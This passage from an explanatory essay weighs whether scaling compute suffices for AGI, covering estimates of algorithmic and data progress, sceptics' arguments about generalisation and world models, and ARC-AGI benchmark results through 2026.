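| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Same |

The last row shows that the unit can mislead. Even a huge increase in pretraining would do little to make a base model follow instructions. A small amount of training fixes that, but it doesn't make the model thousands of times better at anything else. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such gains "unhobbling", because they remove obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

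Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. More pretraining tends to help with everything, while many of these techniques help with only one kind of task. The results still count against the idea that developers had nearly used up the easy fixes by 2023, since newer techniques kept improving on older ones and researchers could combine several. But many of the techniques worked only in large models, so they depended partly on scale.

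The unit also can't measure progress on an ability that older methods could not have produced at any practical scale. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. They thought this figure understated progress, because making an ability possible for the first time probably matters more than later reducing the compute it needs.

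### Three estimates of yearly progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly methods improve, using the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. It fits these results with a version of the Chinchilla formula that lets each parameter and each token count for more every year. In the version that fitted best, the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Growth in compute still lowered loss more than better methods did.

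The next estimate used benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute when nothing else changes, and b is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

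This estimate depends heavily on k. If extra compute seems to help little, the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family widens the range to 1 to 50.

By the same figures, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3, or a little over half. The researchers give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for the second figure, so the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths. The estimate also counts reasoning as a better method, although part of the gain from reasoning came from spending more compute on each answer.

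A third estimate is far higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a popular index of ten benchmarks, it tracks how the lowest compute among models that reached that score fell over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was about 60-fold. The post's final estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

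MIRI measured how efficiently later developers can match an existing model. This is easier than building a better one because they can copy published methods and train on the leader's output. Ho and Denain's main estimate excludes models trained this way, and the 2024 estimate also excludes all post-training. Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from these choices.

Some of the measured efficiency gains are noise. In one of MIRI's cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched xAI's Grok 3 about a week after Grok 3's release, with an estimated compute use of roughly a tenth as much. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed, not because training had become ten times more efficient in a week. At individual scores, the yearly efficiency gains ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

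A comparison of two models from Alibaba is more persuasive. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. The two base models had similar scores, so the saving did not come only from longer thinking. With thinking turned on, the newer model was clearly better, but it cost about as much per token and used many more tokens.

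In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both studies by Ho and colleagues, reviewed these and other estimates. He guessed that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He also described a serious objection to his own 2024 result, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

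### Methods that pay off only at scale

Ho doubted that efficiency had improved tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by replacing the newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time. All the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they could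 not test, they got a factor of less than 100, compared with the 22,000 implied by the trend in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap by showing that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. Suppose that an old network's loss above the floor falls as a/C^p as compute C grows, and a new network's falls as b/C^q. To match the new network, the old one needs (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p) operations, so the compute-equivalent gain is

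gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is 1.5 times p, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10, even if nobody invents anything new.

The experiments fit this pattern. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. They estimate that Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes combined by a factor of only 2.6. Together, these changes cut compute by a factor of about 3,360, which is much closer to the earlier estimate. The first two account for 88% of the reduction on a logarithmic scale.

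This progress can't be divided cleanly between methods and compute, because each made the other more valuable. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. The advantage of such a model over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers add compute, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

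The transformer doesn't clearly support either side. It was a one-time discovery, as a sceptic would expect of an easy improvement, but it became more valuable with every increase in compute. Those gains would end if compute stopped growing.

However, the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The results are also sensitive to how well the researchers tuned the LSTM. They did not test different datasets, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models appeared.

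*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that work well at that size, and progress might not have slowed as much as the historical record implies.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is also small over short periods. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves rapidly without more chips. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods seem to reduce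 the computation needed by a factor of 3.3. But some of that reduction came from the larger run. If the company instead used the new methods with 10^25 operations, the old methods might need 2.5×10^25 to match the result, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

By this reasoning, companies that compare their methods every year or so overstate progress only a little, while a comparison with the networks of 2012 overstates it a lot. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

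### Better text

Another answer to Ho's puzzle is that much of the progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Researchers usually calculate "algorithmic progress" as the improvement left after they account for compute, so it includes any improvement in the training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data makes up most of it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

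Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a direct test from September 2026. Patel and co-author J. Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

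Those factors multiply to 44, but the newest dataset and recipe together gave only about a 15-fold saving over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That rate is much slower than any of the three estimates above. Some of the difference is probably because the experiment was too small to show the full benefit of methods designed for large models.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible, for instance by preventing the weights from suddenly becoming unstable or by using memory more efficiently. Measuring the compute saved at small scale doesn't capture this benefit. They also suspect that filtering data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text without losing much.

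The result is the best support for the idea of a one-time gain. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same web archive, and Patel and Han call this "consumption of a finite stock". A developer can throw out the worst pages only once. But the tests did not cover machine-written text or new material from human experts, which companies now buy in large amounts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also predicts that data shortages will slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

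Better datasets don't rule out better learning. Kim and colleagues' changes to training let models learn more from the same text. According to Epoch AI, capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Methods that only help as compute grows don't easily explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at Cohere and now runs the start-up Adaption Labs, uses the progress of small models to argue against scale. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found a systematic trend of small models beating larger ones in two years of results from a public ranking of open models.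 Her 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already questioned whether bigger is always better.

Her examples show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability, but scale also includes the amount of training data. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest datasets held in 2024. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, which was 35 times larger. Training the small model would take about 1.4 times as much compute as training Gopher did. So a small model can match a much larger, older one without any new method if its developer uses the compute to train on more text instead of making the model bigger.

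Small models also often learn from large ones. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, not counting the teacher's own training. Learning from a teacher reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but the large model has to be trained first, and a student rarely goes far beyond its teacher. This can't be the whole explanation for progress, however, because estimates that try to exclude such models still find rapid improvement.

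Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems* reports a related prediction from MIT's FutureTech group that models built with limited resources could soon perform about as well as the leading ones. The group compared a leading model whose training budget grew 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget stayed at $1,000 (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). Scaling laws favour the cheap model in the long run, because the leader has less and less avoidable loss left to remove. But if Branwen is right about the value of the last small drops in loss, two models could have nearly the same loss and very different abilities. Gundlach and colleagues, from the same group, found that better methods had mostly helped the developers with the most compute.

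In an interview with the Indian Express, *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), Hooker said that scaling laws were "broken" and that scaling the transformer further would not bring gains. Pressed on whether pretraining still helped, she said more narrowly that she doubted anyone would make their model four times larger in the next year, "even if you’re still seeing some gains". That is a claim about what companies will find worth paying for, and it could be true even if the scaling laws hold. She also expected good returns from reinforcement learning, better data and longer thinking, so she disagrees much more with the strong scaling claim than with the weaker one, which includes ordinary engineering.

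### Training aimed at the tests

All of these estimates except the first rely on benchmarks, and developers know which benchmarks people watch. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for reinforcement learning, such as practice tasks in web browsing or financial modelling in Excel. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

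Patel sees this spending as evidence that models still learn poorly, since a human-like learner could pick up software such as Excel on the job, without a course built for each program. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People also take courses, and practice on many different programs might teach a model something about software in general. Testing the model on programs it never practised on would help show whether it does.

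A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the questions, as one Qwen model probably had with MATH-500. A critic commenting on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* raised a similar objection to its estimate, arguing that later models seem more efficient than they are because they have had more training aimed at benchmarks and more chance to see the questions. The author accepted both as important limitations.

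New or private questions can separate gains in ability from gains that come from familiarity with the test. Suppose an old model scores 60% on a public test and 58% on new questions of the same difficulty, while its successor scores 80% and 70%. The public score rose by 20 points, but the score on new questions rose by only 12, so the other 8 points probably came from familiarity with the public test. Writing new questions of equal difficulty is hard, however.

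Results on less familiar tasks are mixed. Progress on the programming test WeirdML did not accelerate, but Astra scored very highly on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

In benchmark data collected by Ho and colleagues in 2025, a single capability score per model explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. A single score would be a poor guide to individual results if companies improved their models mainly by training for particular tests. There were also signs of specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench and worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. General improvement therefore seems to account for most of the differences in these scores, at least on mathematics and reasoning, which make up a large part of the tests. The data are less informative about work that no benchmark covers.

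## What sceptics say scale cannot supply, and how those claims have fared

A model can improve on every benchmark and still lack an ability that people have. Sceptics think more compute and data won't enable a model to learn reliably from a few examples, keep learning after training, understand the physical world or reason about unfamiliar problems. Some of these claims are precise enough to compare with results from 2026.

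### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever played a major role in starting the scaling era. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that showed what large neural networks could do, and co-founded OpenAI. He now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the "age of scaling" had lasted from about 2020 to 2025. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make models different, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

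Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. That might explain why a model with excellent test scores can fix one bug by adding another, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

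One reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, and says that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people simply have a better way of learning.

He says he has opinions about what that principle is but can't discuss them, so nobody can check whether a future system uses it. He also acknowledges that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the gap would be a matter of scale.

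Sutskever does discuss one possible improvement, the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any reward, and it learns nothing until then. With a good value function, training could discourage a bad choice as soon as the estimate fell. But Sutskever says training could achieve the same results without a value function, only more slowly. A value function would therefore make training more efficient, much like the dense rewards that Setlur and Kumar tested, but it can't be the missing principle.

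Optimists can answer that pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison is how much experience a trained model needs to learn something new. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize found that it used 51.7% fewer moves per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. It is harder to answer Patel's other point, that a senior researcher can teach a junior one by talking and showing examples of work, while a developer teaching a model a skill often has to build a practice environment and a way to grade the results.

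Sutskever also calls people's robustness "staggering". METR's time horizons give some idea of how far models fell short of it. METR times skilled people on tasks, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In its first report on the method, in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of one hour would imply an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than a minute. An employer who needs work done right almost every time would therefore find the model much less capable than its 50% horizon suggests.

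The horizons of later models are much longer but harder to measure. The method needs tasks that a model often fails, and very long tasks are expensive to write and time. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few results. Most of the tasks also have clear goals and a definite end, unlike many jobs.

### Learning on the job

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever objects that a human being would not qualify, because nobody starts out knowing how to do all those jobs, and people learn a job after they get it. He would rather build something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

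Hooker makes a similar argument about continual learning. She told the Indian Express that people's intelligence keeps developing after they leave secondary school, whereas a released model stays as it is while its developer moves on to the next one. She thinks putting a long history into the prompt doesn't solve this, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Most continual learning today is retraining on more data, which is expensive. Her company is trying to change a model's behaviour without the usual training, either by altering the weights directly or by changing how the model chooses its tokens.

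Rich Sutton is also a sceptic, although supporters of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning in the 1980s, and Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. The algorithm lets a learner correct its predictions along the way. For example, a driver who expects a 30-minute trip but meets heavy traffic after ten minutes can revise the estimate for that road before the trip ends. A language model with frozen weights makes no lasting correction of this kind while people use it.

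If these critics are right, a model with frozen weights should not improve over months in a job as a new employee would. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0% for long-term memory storage, which fits this prediction. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which shows that a system can learn a good deal without changing its weights. But Astra only had to remember what happened within one game, so the test doesn't show whether playing one game would make it better at the next, or whether it could come to understand a company over a year.

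Optimists think longer prompts, good notes and frequent new releases may be enough. Retraining a model every few months also gives it new experience, though not of a particular user's workplace. Patel points out that AI systems could have a large advantage over people. If copies of one model learned thousands of different jobs and developers could combine what they had learned, a single model could do all of them. Nobody has shown how to combine that learning reliably, and sceptics can fairly say that doing so requires the method they think is missing.

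### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025 that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. He wants to build systems around a world model, an internal model of how things behave that can predict the results of an action. An agent with a good world model could predict the results of several actions and then take only the most promising one.

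A language model also has to learn something about the world to predict text, but LeCun thinks predicting every word or pixel is the wrong goal. A video of a tree in the wind shows how each leaf moves, and almost none of that detail matters to someone deciding whether to walk underneath. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first compresses its input into a more abstract form and then predicts in that form, so it can ignore the leaves if they don't help it predict anything important.

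According to Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 could follow commands to move particular objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to cause and effect in general, so that a system could also plan how to enter a new market by breaking the goal into smaller steps. So far, planning with such models works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

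Language models are surprisingly weak at physical and visual tasks. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. People scored 90.1%, according to Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), which adds that AI also lagged at learning from video and did poorly at household tasks outside controlled settings. Stanford's index also recorded rapid progress in software, with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programs, rising from 60% to nearly 100% in a year (The Decoder, *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, 2026).

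That contrast is roughly what LeCun's view predicts, but it has another possible explanation. Developers have spent far more effort on programming than on clocks or housework, and text contains much more about programs than about how a wet plate feels. A developer could probably teach a model to read clocks by training it on enough pictures of them. LeCun would have stronger evidence if models stayed bad at physical tasks even after training on large amounts of video and robot experience.

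World models and scaling may also be more compatible than LeCun suggests. Google DeepMind combined the two in early 2025, when it announced that it would build "massive" generative models to simulate the world. If JEPA works, developers will presumably train it with as much compute as they can get. That would support both LeCun's view of what models should predict and Sutton's argument for general methods that use more computation.

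### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, has argued since 2022 that scaling will not lead to AGI and that the field needs new architectures. He thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, in which a program works with explicit rules and variables. A rule such as "move every blue square one step left" applies to any number of squares in any position, including arrangements the program has not seen before.

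François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, makes a related distinction between the skills a system already has and its ability to acquire new ones. He argues that a system can look intelligent because its developer trained it on so many tasks that few test questions are new to it. His tests therefore use puzzles that require little knowledge and follow a different rule each time.

In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that coloured shapes fall as if pulled by gravity, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that at least two solved it. People as a group could therefore solve every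 task, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%.

In May 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize, and the best entry in a competition for cheap, open systems had scored 24% at $0.20 per task. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. In September, OpenAI published its own table with a top score of 95.0%.

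This was a setback for anyone who thought language models could not solve such puzzles. It is less clear how much the result shows about general reasoning, because a narrow system can also score well on the easier version, ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in about four hours on a single chip. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and made many altered copies of the practice puzzles. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two tries at each, but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

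Marcus's proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic systems also has some support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic system they built, AlexNot, which searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. When they combined it with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, the pair scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, compared with 24% for the network alone. But large language models had by then solved about three times as many tasks without an added symbolic system, though at a far higher cost.

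### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released the third version in March 2026. It consists of 135 simple games with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and make a plan. Untrained people solved all the games.

The score depends on how many moves a player makes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

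score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for a level can't exceed 100%. If that player needed ten moves, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The formula therefore heavily penalises a model that tries everything until something works. It counts only moves that change the game, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

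When the test came out, no leading model scored even 1%. The scores then rose as follows:

| Model | Standard harness | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's result "scandalously" bad compared with people and just as scandalously good compared with earlier models. He noted that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra mastered it in September, with preserved reasoning.

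OpenAI thought the standard harness was unfair to its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on preserved reasoning and compressed histories, two features that any OpenAI customer can use and that later helped Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Chollet accepted much of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to software designed for the benchmark but not to general features that all users can turn on. The distinction matters because software written for one game can account for most of a model's score on it. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

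The Next Web was more sceptical about Astra's 99.9%. With preserved reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. The Next Web concluded that the harness had made the difference. The harness does explain the gap between Astra's two scores, but not Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol on the standard harness, and it also had a large lead with preserved reasoning. The comparison with preserved reasoning is rougher because OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% itself, possibly on a different set of games. OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times the 7.8% Sol scored on the standard harness.

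Later results support this. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% when it could save the board to a file, search a record of past moves and write its own programs, and that the same model scored 100% with Nvidia's harness. These are companies' own figures for their own products, but they suggest that Opus 5's 30.2% reflected poor access to its own history more than an inability to work out the rules.

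How Astra played also matters for Marcus's argument. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes used a compact, code-like shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans. One line, for example, held a plan to make three changes, in order, to the lengths of two mechanisms. Marcus could say this supports him, because the model did best when it worked with explicit symbols. But no one had built a symbolic system into it, so a supporter of scaling could say the general method had learned to use symbols where they helped.

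It is less certain that the gains come from a general ability to learn new games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the actual test. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect this. Opus 5 improved much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is one person's test, and it can't show what was in the training data. An equally detailed comparison for Astra on private games would be more informative than another high score on ARC-AGI-3.

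Astra's efficiency also depends on whether one counts moves or money. Chollet's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as a person, and ARC Prize measures this in moves. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, which is at least $139 a game, since there are only 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed. This gap may not last, because the price of a given ability tends to fall quickly. A person's wage is also a poor measure of how much energy a brain needs to learn.

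ARC Prize called Astra's results a "step-function change" and said it had cleared the bar that ARC-AGI-3 set. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. Sceptics think this is sensible, because developers can eventually train for any fixed test. Optimists see another supposed barrier that lasted about six months, followed by the search for a new one. Both descriptions are fair, because ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but its prediction about the number of moves failed.

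### The optimists' case

Optimists point out that models have repeatedly overcome supposed barriers. PaLM scored above chance on the word-meaning test that had made GPT-3's developers doubt its architecture. In late 2024, journalists declared that scaling had stopped working just as reasoning models were beginning to succeed. The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and then the games of ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved within months.

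Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still expects gains from pretraining. According to the Indian Express, he also said in early 2026 that reinforcement learning on a broader mix of tasks, beyond mathematics contests and programming, could improve a model's general intelligence. Pretraining offers a precedent, since GPT-3 could do many tasks nobody had trained it for. If reinforcement learning works the same way, the narrow habits Sutskever describes could mean that developers have not yet used enough different environments. Hooker agrees with Amodei about this.

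Patel's objection that a good learner would not need a separate environment for each skill applies here too. A good test would be to train a model on a hundred kinds of work and measure whether it gets better at a kind it wasn't trained on, and whether that benefit grows as developers add more kinds to the training.

The record of fallen barriers also strongly supports the claim that scale and ordinary engineering are enough, but it gives less support to the claim that scale alone is enough. Reasoning models needed reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and Astra's near-perfect score depended on software that preserved its reasoning. The record also leaves out predictions that overestimated progress. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as it's usually understood", yet fourteen months later he was still looking for a breakthrough.

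### Whether AI will find the missing ideas

Even if some principle is missing, AI may help people discover it. In March 2026, Altman said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would be as large an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. He suggested using AI to look for it.

Altman said that a better architecture than the transformer probably exists, and Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling was not enough. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman does not say that AGI is impossible without a better architecture. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer cut the compute needed for the largest training runs of 2023 by a factor of about 350. Another gain of that size could bring AGI much closer even if the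 current architecture would have got there eventually. Still, Altman's remark fits badly with the strong claim that developers already have everything they need.

AI companies say their models already speed up research. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave part of the credit for the Gemini 4 models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. He did not explain how Google uses it, and he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

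All of these figures come from the companies, and none of them measures scientific progress. A model could write 80% of the code while people still chose every experiment. Speeding up one part of the work may also do little to speed up the whole. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve agent made an important component of Gemini 23% faster. If that component took up 5% of training time, the whole training run would be only about 1% faster.

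A rapid takeoff depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, a loop that just sustains itself turns each gain into another of equal size, so the present loop would turn a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.1 to 0.2, followed by ever smaller ones. Including the original gain, the total would be 1.11 to 1.25, a useful boost but not an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also found that month that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

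Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The feedback may also strengthen as models take over more of the research. Even weak feedback could help find a missing principle, because finding one good idea does not require a runaway process. Sutskever notes that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thinks equals about two of today's. He believes the field now has plenty of compute and too few ideas. If so, models that mostly write code faster will not help much until they also come up with good ideas.

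Patel pointed out that many ideas look promising in small experiments, and that researchers learned the transformer was special partly by testing it at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 new ideas would need a lot of compute to find out which one was the next transformer, whether its researchers were people or AI systems. Finding a replacement for current methods may therefore require scale, even if scaling the current methods isn't enough for AGI.

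### What researchers expect

The most widely quoted survey on the question appeared in a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was close to the strong claim, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a mixture of scale, new training methods and better tools. The answers, which predate Opus 5 and Astra, show that in early 2025 most of these researchers did not believe scaling alone would be enough, but not what they thought was missing or how long it would take to find.

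A newer judgement comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November, the 2026 panel wrote that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was now running into limits on data and compute. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel, whose 12 members included Hooker and Peter Norvig (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel was small, and its report gives an agreed view rather than a count of opinions.

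According to the headline of Constantin's article, scaling is "running out of road". The panel's own conclusions, reproduced by Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, are milder. The panel describes a shift towards reasoning and towards using more compute when models answer questions, which many optimists would call another kind of scaling. It also observes that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the current pace continues.
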